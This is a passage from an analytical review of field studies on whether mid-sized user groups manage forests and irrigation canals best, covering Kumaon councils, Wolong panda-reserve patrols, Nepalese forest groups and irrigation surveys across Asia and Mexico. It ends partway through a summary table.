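Agrawal and Yadama estimated a path model, a set of linked equations that separates a factor's direct association with forest condition from its indirect association through other factors, here mainly guarding. The figures below are in standard deviations, so a total association of 0.24 means that when a factor is one standard deviation higher, forest condition is about a quarter of a standard deviation better.

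| Factor | Direct | Indirect, mainly through guarding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households in the user group | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Village land per household | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Age of the council | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Number of tree species | not estimated | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Councils with about 74 more households (one standard deviation) hired a guard for about 19 days longer, and longer guarding was associated with better forests. But among councils that hired guards for the same length of time, the larger ones had slightly worse forests. These two effects nearly cancel, so the total effect of group size is too small to distinguish from zero. Land per household mattered about twelve times as much as group size.

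This result could mean that size has no effect, or that the effect follows a curve that the model missed, because path models of this kind fit straight lines. Suppose that councils of 20, 90 and 160 households hired guards for three, seven and three months. The best straight line through those points is flat, so the method would find no effect even though the middle council hired guards for more than twice as long as the others. Agrawal and Yadama suspected a curve, for the same reasons that Agrawal gave in his study of five councils.

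The survey could have tested this far better than the study of 28 councils, because it included many more households in large groups. The median council had 70 households and the mean was 87, so the larger half of the councils averaged at least 105. A simple first step would have been to compare guarding in councils of 50, 100 and 150 households before formally testing for an inverted U.

The positive link between size and guarding is evidence against the idea that large councils generally stop guarding. It is consistent with the averages from the 28 councils, where the large councils still raised almost four times as much as the small ones. A curve that rises steeply and then falls only part of the way back would also produce a modest upward slope.

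The survey probably missed some of the worst councils. A council that has stopped working is less likely to have a valid address or a head who answers letters, and more than half of the 600 provided no usable data. If failure was most common among the smallest and largest councils, the survey would have understated how much worse they did than mid-sized ones.

### Councils after the 1990s

Both studies compare different villages at one time. Agrawal and Yadama point out that such data cannot show how changes within a village would affect its forest. A village that grew from 50 households to 150 would keep its history, leaders and disputes with neighbours, and might manage its forest better or worse than a village that had always had 150.

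A council can also decline at a favourable size. IndiaSpend's *How Van Panchayats, Meant To Protect Uttarakhand's Forests, Are Losing Their Relevance* describes Meora, where 52 households manage about 20 hectares. That number of households is well within the range that did best in the 1990s. Chandan Singh, who headed the council from 2000 to 2013, noticed its once regular meetings becoming rare during those years and afterwards. When the council does meet, at most five to ten people come.

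One village cannot overturn an average, but it suggests that something other than size can decide whether a council stays active. In *Uttarakhand's van panchayats survived the British*, Mishra blames the state, accusing it of talking about decentralisation while steadily taking control of the forests away from villagers. The 1976 amendments had already moved in that direction. If officials decide who may be fined and how the income may be spent, villagers have less reason to attend meetings, however many households there are.

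## Do other forests show the same curve?

The evidence from Kumaon is weakest for large groups, because only three councils show the decline. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, found a similar curve with far more data in a Chinese nature reserve. Groups of eight or nine households put in the most work per household, and forest cover grew most under groups of nine. They say they were the first to test for a curve in field data while controlling for other differences between groups.

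But a group of nine would have been smaller than any council in the Kumaon sample, and some of Nepal's most active forest groups have several hundred households.

### Paid patrols in a panda reserve

The Wolong Nature Reserve covers about 200,000 hectares of mountains in Sichuan province and is home to about 4,900 people. In 2001, after three decades of damage to the forest, the reserve's administrative bureau began paying local households to watch for illegal logging. It first planned to give each household its own parcel, but so many small parcels would have been hard to mark out and costly to manage. Instead, it drew larger parcels along rivers, ridges and valleys, and assigned each one to between 1 and 16 households. In total, about 1,100 households took charge of about 40,100 hectares.

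Households in a 2007 survey received about 860 yuan a year on average. Each group decided how often to patrol and whether to take turns. The bureau inspected the parcels twice a year. If it found illegal logging, it cut the pay of every household in the group, unless they had reported the offender.

Wolong relies on mutual monitoring, whereas the Kumaon councils hired guards. A single household in Wolong can patrol its parcel, and the bureau pays for its time, so even the smallest group can afford patrols. The lumpiness of monitoring, which holds back small villages in Agrawal and Goyal's model, can therefore hardly explain why small groups in Wolong would do worse.

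Wolong is a good place to study group size because households could not choose their parcel or their partners, so a well-run group could not attract new members and friends could not arrange to work together. Yang and colleagues also found no significant relationship between group size and eleven household characteristics, including income, education and cropland. Group size was related only to how far a household lived from its parcel and how much the bureau paid the household.

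### The estimates for effort and forest cover

To measure effort, Yang and colleagues asked 156 randomly chosen households how often they had patrolled in 2007 and for how long, counting eight hours as a day. The average was 5.2 days a year, but 47 households had not patrolled at all, and 14 had patrolled for 20 days or more. Yang and colleagues treated 20 days as the maximum because the highest payment would buy about that much labour at local wages. They used a Tobit model, a type of regression for data in which many observations are at a minimum or maximum.

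For forest cover, they compared satellite maps from 2001 and 2007 for 151 parcels. Both models include group size and its square. If the coefficient on group size is positive and the coefficient on its square is negative, results can rise with group size and then fall.

| | Monitoring days per household | Change in forest cover |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 156 households | 151 parcels |
| Group size (standard error) | 1.331 (0.408) | 0.0072 (0.0036) |
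| Group size squared (standard error) | −0.128 (0.041) | −0.00106 (0.00048) |
| Group size at the peak | 8 or 9 households | 9 households |
| Estimate at the peak | 9.2 days a year | 15.8 percentage points |

By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The effort estimates easily meet this threshold, while the forest cover estimates barely do.

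The effort model controls for household size, number of workers, education, income, the share of income from farming, distance to the main road, and whether a household member or close relative was a local leader. Households with a leader in the family did 54 per cent less monitoring. Villagers explained that they did not dare to cut trees in these households' parcels because they often needed the households' help, so a household's standing in the village can protect a forest without patrols.

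The forest model controls for the parcel's area, area per household, elevation, slope, wetness, original forest cover, and distance to the main road and the nearest house. It also allows for similarities between neighbouring parcels, because forest recovers faster next to other forest. For a parcel that is average in all these respects, the coefficients imply the following gains:

| Households guarding the parcel | Estimated gain in forest cover, 2001–2007 (percentage points) |
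|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 14.4 |
| 9 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 14.7 |
| 16 | 10.2 |

Very small and very large groups did clearly worse than groups of nine households, but group size made a difference of less than 1.5 points among groups of five to twelve. The bureau would therefore have gained little by changing groups of six or twelve into groups of nine. Within this range, the forest's starting condition often mattered more than group size, since a parcel with 10 points more forest cover in 2001 gained 2.7 points less.

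When Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the same parcels, group size had no significant effect on forest cover. Agrawal and Yadama may have missed a curve in the same way in their survey of Kumaon councils, but we can't tell from the Wolong result whether they did.

Effort per household is a reasonable measure in Wolong because the bureau gave larger groups larger parcels to keep the area per household similar. If those areas are about equal, more days per household also means more days per hectare. A group's total effort might peak at a larger size than its effort per household. Nine households working 9.2 days each provide 83 days in total, and a group of 16 would match that with 5.2 days each.

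### Longer walks, higher pay and a missing parcel

The bureau gave larger groups more distant parcels and slightly higher pay, and both could affect how much work households report. Yang and colleagues counted the walk to and from the parcel as monitoring, so a household that patrols eight times a year and walks an extra hour each way reports two more days of effort, even if it spends no more time watching the forest. Longer walks may account for part of the rise in effort as groups grow to nine households.

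Yang and colleagues reply that distance and pay could not have produced the curve because their effects on effort are straight lines. That is true of either factor by itself, but adding a straight-line effect to a decline can produce a curve. Suppose households in groups of 1, 8 and 16 spend 6, 5 and 1 days a year watching the forest, and 0.4, 3.2 and 6.4 days walking to it. They would report 6.4, 8.2 and 7.4 days of effort. The middle group would appear to do the most, even though time spent in the forest falls with group size.

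They also used distance and pay as instruments to separate the effect of group size from other influences. An instrument is a factor that is related to group size but affects effort only through group size. The curve remained statistically significant with pay as the instrument, but the evidence for it was weaker with distance. Neither instrument is convincing, because both factors can affect effort directly. Walking counts as part of reported effort, and higher pay gives a household a reason to patrol more.

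The forest-cover result avoids the first of these problems, because satellite maps do not depend on how households count their time, but it has other weaknesses. Yang and colleagues dropped one of the 152 parcels on the bureau's map, a nine-household parcel on the edge of the reserve where tourism had led to intensive land conversion. A statistical test identified it as the only outlier. Dropping it is defensible, since patrols against illegal logging would probably not have prevented the development. But nine households is exactly the group size at which the curve peaks, and this parcel's forest did far worse than the model predicted. Including it would have lowered the peak by an amount that Yang and colleagues do not report.

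Other checks are more reassuring because they show that a few parcels at the extremes did not create the curve. It remained statistically significant without the 23 parcels guarded by single households, and also without the two parcels guarded by 15 and 16 households. But the map left out about 15,800 hectares, all guarded by single households, so the estimate for single households comes from a small share of them.

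Yang and colleagues could not test directly whether more patrolling led to more forest. They surveyed only some households in each group, perhaps two out of ten, so they didn't know how much work whole groups had done. Their main evidence for the link is that effort and forest cover peak at about the same group size. They also cite a comparison in which panda habitat recovered faster in parcels guarded by households than in parcels guarded by the government. That suggests household patrols helped, but doesn't show which group size helped most.

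### More free riders and more people to complain

To explain the curve, Yang and colleagues used survey data for 2009 from 113 households in groups of 2 to 16. About a quarter were free riders, who took the bureau's money but reported doing no monitoring. Thirty-eight per cent of the households belonged to groups whose members punished free riders themselves, by deducting pay or criticising them openly. Yang and colleagues call this strong enforcement.

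They used a path model, as Agrawal and Yadama had done in Kumaon, to separate two effects of group size on free riding:

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| One more household → free riding | +0.146 |
| One more household → stronger enforcement | +0.103 |
| Strong enforcement → free riding | −0.522 |

The first coefficient is the direct effect of group size. The indirect effect, through enforcement, is 0.103 × −0.522, or about −0.054, so the net effect is about +0.09. Stronger enforcement offsets more than a third of the direct effect, but larger groups still have more free riding overall.

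Yang and colleagues read the first coefficient as a 15 per cent increase in the probability of free riding for each added household. It is safer to treat the coefficients as steps on a scale of how inclined a household is to free ride, because a constant increase of 15 percentage points per household would raise the probability by more than 200 points between 2 households and 16, which is impossible.

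Villagers gave a reason why enforcement might grow stronger as groups get larger. One said that a household that skips its patrols hears complaints from one neighbour in a group of two, but may hear them from nine in a group of ten. Carpenter's experiments, in which each free rider in a larger group had more people watching them, suggest a similar advantage.

But the path model cannot produce a curve, because all its links are straight lines. Each added household raises free riding by the same 0.09, whether the group grows from two to three or from 15 to 16. For the curve to peak at eight or nine households, enforcement would have to outweigh the temptation to free ride when groups are small, but not when they are large. Yang and colleagues suggest that the balance shifts this way, but they did not estimate the links separately for small and large groups.

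The results are also hard to fit together. If free riding increases with every added household but average effort still rises until groups reach eight or nine, the households that do patrol would have to work considerably more in mid-sized groups than in small ones. Their neighbours may pressure them to do more, or they may just have further to walk.

Circumstances also differed between the two surveys. The Wenchuan earthquake of 2008 struck between them, and households in the first sample earned on average 42 per cent of their income from farming, compared with 14 per cent in the second. Free riding in 2009 may therefore have had causes that were less important in 2007.

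### Eighteen forest groups in Nepal

Groups in the hills of Nepal are much larger than those in Wolong. Varughese's *Coping with Changes in Population and Forest Resources* compares 18 of them, each with between 26 and 750 households. The data came from the International Forestry Resources and Institutions programme, which uses the same methods to study forests and their users in many places. Between 1994 and 1997, five-member teams spent four weeks at each site.

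Varughese rated each group's collective activity. Highly active groups had rules for using the forest, organised work in it and had members watch for offenders. Moderately active groups had rules but little or no monitoring. In the remaining groups, people at most chose individually to limit their own use. Villagers judged whether their forest had improved over the previous five years. *Population and Forest Dynamics in the Hills of Nepal*, the book version of the study, adds that district forest officials confirmed most of these judgements.

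Varughese wanted to know whether population growth was ruining the forests, and found little relationship between the two. Collective activity, by contrast, was closely related to forest condition. All five groups with high activity had improving forests. Varughese did not test the effect of group size, but the study lists the number of households in every group, which makes a comparison possible:

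| Households | Groups | High or moderate activity | Forest improving | Forest worsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 to 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 70 to 92 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 105 to 152 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 183 to 750 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The uncertain figure in the last column comes from a forest used by 28 households in Chhimkeshwari, which Varughese lists as stable in one place and worsening in another.

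Larger groups did better, with no sign of a decline. Groups with high activity had 302 households on average, those with moderate activity 156, and those with little or none 79. Seven of the ten groups with more than 100 households had high or moderate activity, compared with three of the eight smaller groups.

With only 18 groups, the pattern could be an accident. If size made no difference, the larger groups would do at least this well about 18 per cent of the time. The perfect record of the five largest groups would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence, because one would pick out those five only after seeing their results. The sites were also not a random sample, since development projects and research programmes had selected them for their own purposes.

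In Kumaon, the three councils with 101 to 175 households raised the least per household. The five Nepalese groups of similar size did not do especially well either, and three of them had little or no collective activity. Varughese's sample would have shown hardly any benefit from size beyond the smallest groups if it had stopped at 152 households. The Kumaon curve might likewise have looked different if the sample had included villages of 400 or 750 households.

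### Crowded forests

In Nepal, the number of households per hectare of forest predicts collective activity better than the total number of households. Eight of the nine groups with more than one household per hectare had high or moderate activity, compared with two of the nine groups with less than one. If crowding made no difference, a difference at least this large in favour of the more crowded forests would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

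The five largest groups all had more than one household per hectare, so their success may have come from crowding. The two groups with plenty of forest and more than 100 households had low activity at most, which supports this interpretation. The sample can't settle the matter, because only one group with a crowded forest had fewer than 100 households. That group, Riyale, had 92 households and moderate activity.

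Crowding could encourage collective action, because a shortage of firewood and fodder gives households a reason to agree on rules and a small forest is easier to watch. Agra's 70 households had a large forest to guard, at 190 hectares. They did not bar people from neighbouring villages, some of whom earned money from a slate quarry in the forest. Agra's committee collapsed in 1990, when villagers divided along party lines after national political upheaval. A new committee dissolved in 1995 because villagers could not agree on fines.

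In Nepal, groups with more forest per household were usually less organised, which fits poorly with one part of Agrawal and Goyal's model. In the model, a household is more willing to pay for guarding if it gets more from the forest, so these groups should find it easier to organise. The result is consistent with the model if scarcity makes the remaining forest more valuable to each household, but the model does not predict it.

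### How groups of 400 and 750 households manage

Raniswara has 404 households in 11 settlements around 300 hectares of forest. Its association formed around 1990 to try to protect a completely bare hillside. By 1997 the forest was improving, and the association was cutting back its timber harvest even though timber was plentiful. Households work in subgroups that weed and protect the part of the forest nearest their homes. Subcommittees decide how much timber each user may take and check what happens to it, and the association adds guards and patrols when demand is high.

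Raniswara therefore gets the money and labour of a large group while organising much of the daily work in smaller ones. A researcher would record one very large, successful group by counting the whole association, but might record several medium-sized ones by counting the subgroups. Some groups in Wolong also divided into smaller teams that took turns, but this had no significant effect on enforcement in the path model.

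Churiyamai, the largest group, has 750 households, a 19-member committee and only 85 hectares of forest. The association pays two full-time guards by charging people who collect leaves and grass and by selling deadwood and fallen trees. Because households pay when they collect, the association does not have to persuade all 750 to pay a yearly charge in advance. Tying payment to use eases the problem of weak exclusion, which makes large villages fail in the model.

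Part of the improvement in Churiyamai's forest may have come from shifting damage to another forest. Strict rules led residents to plant fodder trees on their own land, but also to use a government forest almost two hours' walk away. A study of the community forest alone would count the whole improvement as a success.

Large groups don't always run smoothly either. Barbote had 260 registered households, but many were merchants in a nearby market who neither used the forest nor helped maintain it. These members outnumbered the real users, so the association could rarely assemble enough people to change its rules, including those on membership. Its secretary and chair had also resigned over corruption charges. In the comparison above, Barbote counts as moderately active and its forest as stable, but villagers had begun to see damage in the previous three years.

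The two largest groups grew partly because of how they were managed. Raniswara's association encourages neighbouring settlements to join, because monitoring members costs less than keeping outsiders away. Churiyamai's formed when two rival associations merged to end a boundary dispute. Their success may therefore explain their size, rather than the other way round.

### Wider comparisons

Varughese's pattern may not hold throughout Nepal. Yang and colleagues list Gautam's 2007 study of community forestry there among those that found no significant effect of group size.

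*Explaining Success on the Commons* (Agrawal and Chhatre, 2006) analysed forest condition in 95 cases of community forest management in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh. Yang and colleagues class this as evidence that larger groups do better, without a turning point. The lack of a turning point could mean that results don't decline as groups grow, or that few of the groups were large enough to show a decline.

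The effect of group size may also depend on how success is measured across countries. Forests with more users are more likely to regenerate, up to a point, but the number of users is not significantly related to the probability that a forest degrades. A larger group might therefore be better at planting and protecting young trees but no better at preventing damage. A benefit that levels off is also weaker evidence for an inverted U than one that turns into a loss.

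The Kumaon study left out villages that never formed a council, and most of these comparisons have a similar limitation. Naidu (2005), in *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, avoided it by sampling 54 communities in Himachal Pradesh whether or not they had organised. More than a fifth had not managed their forests collectively in the previous ten years, and some of the others had since stopped. Even this sample probably understates failure, because Naidu excluded communities with serious conflicts.

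Naidu also found that very high inequality of wealth can reduce cooperation. If larger villages tend to be more unequal, researchers who do not measure inequality could mistake its effects for those of size. The Wolong study controlled for each household's own income but not for inequality within groups.

The studies do not point to one best number of households. Effort in Wolong began to fall at group sizes where Kumaon councils were still too small to pay a guard for the winter. Both findings could be true, since Wolong households patrol for themselves and are paid by the government, while Kumaon councils had to raise a guard's wages. Because of this difference, the decline above nine households in Wolong cannot confirm the decline above 100 in Kumaon. The largest groups in Nepal are evidence against any general rule that groups of several hundred households fail.

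| Place and study | Groups and sizes | Outcome | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaon, India (Agrawal and Goyal) | 28 councils, 10 to 175 households | Meetings, budgets and contributions | Inverted U, but only three large councils |
| Kumaon, India (Agrawal and Yadama) | 279 councils, average 87 households | Forest condition | Flat, with only straight lines tested |
| Wolong, China (Yang and colleagues) | 156 households in groups of 1 to 16 | Monitoring days per household | Inverted U, peak at 8 or 9; longer walks may explain part of the rise |
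| Wolong, China (Yang and colleagues) | 151 parcels, 1 to 16 households | Gain in forest cover | Inverted U, peak at 9; nearly flat from 5 to 12 |
| Hills of Nepal (Varughese) | 18 groups, 26 to 750 households | Collective activity and forest trend | Rising, possibly because of crowding |
| Nepal (Gautam) | Community forest groups | Collective action outcomes | No significant effect |
| Himachal Pradesh, India (Agrawal and Chhatre) | 95 cases | Forest condition | Rising |

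## Do irrigation systems show it too?

*The determinants of collective action in irrigation management systems* (Takayama, Matsuda and Nakatani, 2018) is the largest test for a curve. Using data on 104,523 rural communities in Japan, it found an inverted U between the number of farm households and collective irrigation work. Seven comparative studies below, including this one, relate the number of users to how well irrigators cooperate, and only this one found a peak in the middle. Two found that larger groups do worse, and four found no reliable average effect. The count isn't exhaustive, and a study that fits only a straight line can miss a peak.

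### The work that irrigators share

A typical system takes water from a river or reservoir into a main canal, which branches into smaller canals and finally into ditches between the fields. Head-enders are the farmers nearest the intake, and tail-enders are the last to receive water. The farmers on one branch often form a water users' association, which shares out the water and maintains the branch.

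Canal cleaning is the easiest task to divide among any number of people. *What Affects Organization and Collective Action for Managing Resources?* (Meinzen-Dick, Raju and Gulati, 2000) describes how young men in the Chambal system in Rajasthan, India, organised it by giving each farmer a length of canal to clear of silt. Anyone walking past can see which stretch is still blocked. If 60 households share 3,000 metres of canal, each clears 50 metres, and the share is the same for 120 households on a canal twice as long.

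Groups can also punish those who stay away. Some villages that Meinzen-Dick and colleagues visited charged absentees 30 to 60 rupees a day, when a day's labour was worth 30 to 50 rupees. If a farmer refused to pay, the group cut off water to the farmer's fields and doubled the fine. Two groups in the Indira Gandhi system, also in Rajasthan, auctioned the work on the neglected stretch at 5 to 10 rupees a foot. A downstream farmer did the work, and the group made the defaulter pay.

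Sharing water gets harder as the number of farmers grows. Fujita, Hayami and Kikuchi, in *The Conditions of Collective Action for Local Commons Management*, explain that farmers in the Philippines often stagger their planting because that is when rice needs the most water. Farmers at the head of the canal may plant in the first two weeks of the season, those in the middle in the next two, and those at the tail after that. Farmers can also take turns with the water. If each household needs the canal's whole flow for six hours, 28 households can irrigate within a week, but 280 would need ten weeks, so a large group has to divide the flow or split into sections. Farmers at the head also have little reason to keep to their turn, since the water they save benefits only the farmers below them, who cannot do the same for them.

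To catch water theft, an association's leaders can patrol in turns or hire a guard. As in the Himalayan forests, a group has to pay a guard's whole wage whatever its size, so each household pays less when there are more of them. But the guard has to walk the canal, and 200 households on a short canal may be easier to watch than 50 on a long one.

Having many members helps most with lobbying. In 36 of the 48 canal units that Meinzen-Dick and colleagues studied, farmers had jointly asked officials for more water, repairs or better information. The cash cost ranged from 10 rupees for a petition to 7,500 for repeated trips by large groups, and averaged nearly 1,500. Split equally, 1,500 rupees is 50 rupees per household in a group of 30 but only 5 in a group of 300. Officials may also find it harder to ignore 300 households.

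A study of cleaning could therefore find a different effect of group size from a study of water sharing, even on the same canals.

### Tang's case studies and Lam's Nepalese systems

Tang (1992) combined existing case studies of 47 irrigation systems in 15 countries. Farmers ran 29 of them according to *Unequal Irrigators* (Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, 2002), or 37 by another count, and the farmer-run systems had between 7 and 300 users. Within that range, Tang found no statistical relationship between performance and either the number of users or the irrigated area. Tang judged performance mainly by whether farmers followed the rules and how well they maintained the canals.

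In *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity*, Baland and Platteau cite Tang's work as evidence that successful irrigation systems usually operate in fairly small communities. They see good grounds for dividing a large system into units in which farmers can watch one another. But Tang's finding is weak support for keeping groups small. Most of the farmer-run systems he studied were small, so most of the successful ones were too, and size did not distinguish the successful systems from the others.

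Tang could also only use systems that earlier researchers had chosen to describe. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson point out that a community-run system may no longer exist by the time a researcher arrives if its users could not organise or quarrelled too much. If the largest groups failed most often, the surviving ones would make large size look less harmful than it is.

Lam's 1998 study of about 150 systems in Nepal reduces the first problem, because it covers a single country with regionally representative data. Lam used regressions to relate the number of users and the irrigated area to three outcomes: the physical condition of the system, the delivery of water and the productivity of the fields. Neither measure of size was significantly related to any of the three. Who governed the system mattered most. Farmer-run systems did better than government-run ones on all three outcomes, even though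 many of the farmers' dams were made only of mud, trees and stones.

The range of group sizes this result covers is less clear. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report an average of 585 users for the 127 systems in Lam's main data set, but another account puts the largest system at 475 users, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of systems. On either account, Lam's sample included groups larger than any of the 28 Kumaon councils.

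### Tamil Nadu and central Mexico

Bardhan's *Water Community* (2000) estimated the effect of group size in Tamil Nadu, whereas Wade did not estimate it for the 31 villages in neighbouring Andhra Pradesh. Bardhan's survey covered 48 irrigation communities, each in a different village. Half drew water from large canal systems and half from tanks, the region's traditional village reservoirs. The average community had 53 households.

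Bardhan found better cooperation in smaller groups. Cooperation was also better where guards watched the water, where landholdings were more equal and where the community had had access to water for longer. If small groups struggle to pay a guard, as in the Kumaon model, their size could also reduce cooperation, but in Tamil Nadu any such effect did not outweigh the other advantages of being small.

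The average of 53 households is well within the range of 31 to 100 that did best in Kumaon. If the same range were best for irrigation, many of the Tamil Nadu groups should be close to the best size, and smaller groups should do no better. Bardhan's result is therefore evidence against applying the Kumaon range to canals, though it does not rule out that some smaller size is best.

Dayton-Johnson studied 54 farmer-run, reservoir-fed systems in the Mexican state of Guanajuato. They had 123 households on average, more than twice as many as the groups in Tamil Nadu. Dayton-Johnson measured maintenance by how well defined the sides of the canals were, whether the field intakes were in good repair and how well farmers controlled leaks. The number of households made no significant difference, according to a later review of the evidence in *Modes of Collective Action in Village Economies*.

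But maintenance was worse in systems whose members came from more *ejidos*, the farming communities that Mexico's land reform created. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson explain that neighbours can shame or shun a farmer who shirks, but that this pressure is weaker on a farmer from another community. If so, 120 households from one community may cooperate more easily than 60 households from four.

### Land, villages and households in India

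Researchers often measure the size of an irrigation group by the land its canal serves, which can be a poor guide to the number of people. The 48 canal units in Rajasthan and Karnataka show how far apart the two can be. Meinzen-Dick and colleagues studied 12 units in each of four systems:

| System | Households per unit | Hectares per unit | Units in which farmers maintained the branch canal |
|---|---|---|---|
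| Indira Gandhi (Rajasthan) | 30 | 1,300 | 7 of 12 |
| Chambal (Rajasthan) | 120 | 305 | 4 of 12 |
| Upper Krishna (Karnataka) | 175 | 296 | 8 of 12 |
| Krishna Raja Sagar (Karnataka) | 306 | 329 | 10 of 12 |

The units in the Indira Gandhi system had about four times as much land as those in the other systems but by far the fewest households. Maintenance was most common in the system with the most households per unit and least common in the one with the second fewest. Maintenance therefore didn't peak in mid-sized groups, but these four averages are weak evidence about the effect of group size because the systems also differ in rainfall, age and how long people have lived there.

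Meinzen-Dick and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how a factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. An extra 100 hectares raised the odds that a unit had an irrigation organisation by about 36 per cent. With each extra village, the odds that farmers jointly maintained the canal fell by about a third, although this estimate was slightly less than twice its standard error. The number of villages had no detectable effect on lobbying. The researchers did not estimate the effect of the number of households in any of these models.

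The result for land reflects the choices of officials more than those of farmers. Only 4 of the 36 randomly chosen units had an organisation. The researchers found the other 12 organisations by deliberately picking places that had one. Government staff had set up most of them, and Meinzen-Dick and colleagues suggest that smaller areas were less likely to attract the staff's attention. They still advise governments to begin with somewhat larger areas, but warn that there may be an upper limit.

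### Larger associations in the Philippines

In 1998 Fujita and colleagues surveyed 46 farmers' associations in the Philippines, which had 374 farm households on average. The government had encouraged farmers to form them after it ran short of money to maintain its canals. Fujita and colleagues recorded whether each association organised four activities: cleaning the canals (74 per cent did), coordinating planting (57 per cent), rotating water (54 per cent) and monitoring farmers (52 per cent). Thirteen associations did all four and nine did none.

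They combined the four activities into one score with an average of zero. The 28 more active associations averaged 1.1 and the other 18 averaged −1.8. In regressions on the 42 associations with complete data, cooperation declined with size:

| Measure of size | Change in score | Ratio of estimate to standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more households | −0.12 | 1.79 |
| 100 more hectares | −0.086 | 2.36 |
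| One more village | +0.011 | 0.24 |

The number of households has a small and uncertain effect. An extra 100 households would close only about 4% of the gap between an average active association and an average inactive one, and the estimate is less than twice its standard error. Before adjustment for other differences, active associations averaged 371 households and inactive ones 379.

Because the model also holds households per hectare constant, an association can gain households only by gaining land. The estimate therefore cannot separate the difficulty of organising more people from that of covering more ground. Other results suggest that distance is much of the problem. Inactive associations served 608 hectares on average, compared with 421 for active ones, and associations with more households per hectare cooperated better.

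Water supply mattered far more than size. The score was 2.15 lower where water was plentiful along the whole canal than where water was scarce throughout, because farmers with plenty of water gain little from organising. In the same model, a group would need about 1,800 more households for its score to fall as much. Cooperation was also poor where farmers at the head of the canal had plenty of water and those at the tail were severely short.

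Good officials may make up for an unfavourable group size. About 15 per cent of the associations had help from local irrigation agency staff whom leaders and farmers unanimously described as excellent, and all of these associations were active. Fujita and colleagues caution that an official might have earned this reputation partly by working with an association that would have succeeded anyway.

The regressions include no squared term, so they could not have shown a peak at a middle group size. The associations average 374 households, and many could be past the peak of a curve that rises only among much smaller groups.

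### A lottery for land in Sri Lanka

In all of these studies, canals with large groups may differ from canals with small ones in ways that the researchers did not measure. A settlement scheme in southern Sri Lanka comes closer to an experiment. Between 1995 and 2008, the Walawe Left Bank project repaired and extended a large irrigation system. Settlers received similar plots, with 0.2 hectares to live on and either 1.0 hectare of irrigated rice land or 0.8 hectares for other crops. Farmers with irrigated land had to register with the organisation on their canal, so where a household's plot was located determined the size of its group. The government allotted some of the land by lottery.

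*Modes of Collective Action in Village Economies* follows 186 of these households through surveys between 2001 and 2009. The median organisation had 126 households. The researchers recorded whether each household had given money or labour to irrigation maintenance, money for ceremonies such as festivals and funerals, or labour for community work such as cleaning roads.

Of the households that reported how they got their irrigated land, only 29 per cent had got it by lottery, while 46 per cent had taken the area they preferred. For residential plots, the lottery's share was 24 per cent. About half of the households had been able to ask for a particular plot, mostly because they had lived in the area before the project and had to move.

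The researchers argue that group size was still close to random for these households, because before construction nobody knew the canals' exact routes or how many farmers would share each one. This is reasonable, but households in organisations above the median size differed in some ways from the rest. They had more unirrigated land (2.0 hectares compared with 1.3), less irrigated land (1.0 compared with 1.4) and more children (2.1 compared with 1.4). The models adjust for these differences. Assigning people to canals by lottery also doesn't make the canals alike, so a long canal with many users might still have poorer soil or a less reliable supply.

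In 2009 the researchers ran two games to measure generosity and willingness to cooperate. In one, a player received 500 rupees, about a day's wage, and could give some of it to an anonymous neighbour. In the other, four players could each pay into a common fund. The researchers doubled the fund and divided it equally among the players.

The table compares contributions in smaller and larger organisations and gives three estimates of the effect of 100 more households. The first comes from a simple model. The other two come from models in which the effect can vary with a household's land and its behaviour in the games, and are for a household that is average in these respects.

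| Contribution | Smaller organisations | Larger organisations | Simple model (points) | Varying effects, comparing households (points) | Varying effects, comparing each household with itself over time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for irrigation | 28.8% | 21.2% | +2.2 | +3.5 | +5.9 |
| Labour for irrigation | 20.1% | 16.4% | +0.2 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Money for ceremonies | 56.2% | 62.5% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −4.6 |
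| Labour for community work | 74.0% | 77.8% | −1.8 | −3.0 | −6.2 |

None of the four estimates from the simple model differs reliably from zero. The most precise estimate, for irrigation money, is compatible, given its standard error, with anything from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 5 points for every 100 households.

The researchers base their main conclusions on the model in the last column. In it, larger groups make about 80 per cent of households more likely to give money for irrigation, and about 50 per cent of households more likely to give labour. They make more than 80 per cent of households less likely to contribute to ceremonies and community work. The researchers conclude that free riding is less of a problem in irrigation maintenance than in community events, and less of a problem with money than with labour. One reason they give is that an organisation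 can easily check who has paid a fee.

Irrigation is ahead of community events in both of the last two columns when money is compared with money and labour with labour, which makes that conclusion more credible. But the unadjusted averages point the other way. Households in larger organisations contributed less often to irrigation and more often to the other activities, so the conclusion depends heavily on how the models adjust for land and other differences.

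The last column also makes little use of the lottery, which created differences between households by placing them on different canals. Its model compares each household with itself over time, so it discards those differences and relies on changes in group size. Some of these changes may have occurred because a canal arrived, since the researchers counted the village as the group wherever there was no irrigation. The models do allow for changes that affected a whole block of the project. The simple model relies more directly on the differences that the lottery helped to create, and it shows no clear effect of group size.

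The effect of group size depends considerably on whether a household has land. In the last model, 100 more households would make a landless household that gave nothing in either game about 6 percentage points less likely to pay for irrigation and about 12 points less likely to do community work. The researchers call this free riding. That seems right for community work, because landless households use the roads too. But they gain little from a clean canal, and that may be the only reason they don't pay for one.

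The researchers also estimated the effect separately for organisations above and below the median size. For three of the four activities, all except irrigation labour, extra households reduced contributions in the smaller organisations, and the effect was more negative there than in the larger ones. This is nearly the opposite of an inverted U with its peak near the median, where extra households would raise contributions in the smaller organisations and reduce them in the larger ones. A peak could still exist among much smaller groups, since even the organisations below the median averaged 83 households.

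### Only the Japanese study finds a peak

| Study | Sample | Measure of size | Outcome | Result for larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Farmer-run systems with 7 to 300 users, several countries | Users, land | Rule-following, maintenance | No relationship |
| Lam | About 150 systems, Nepal | Users, land | Condition, water delivery, productivity | No significant effect |
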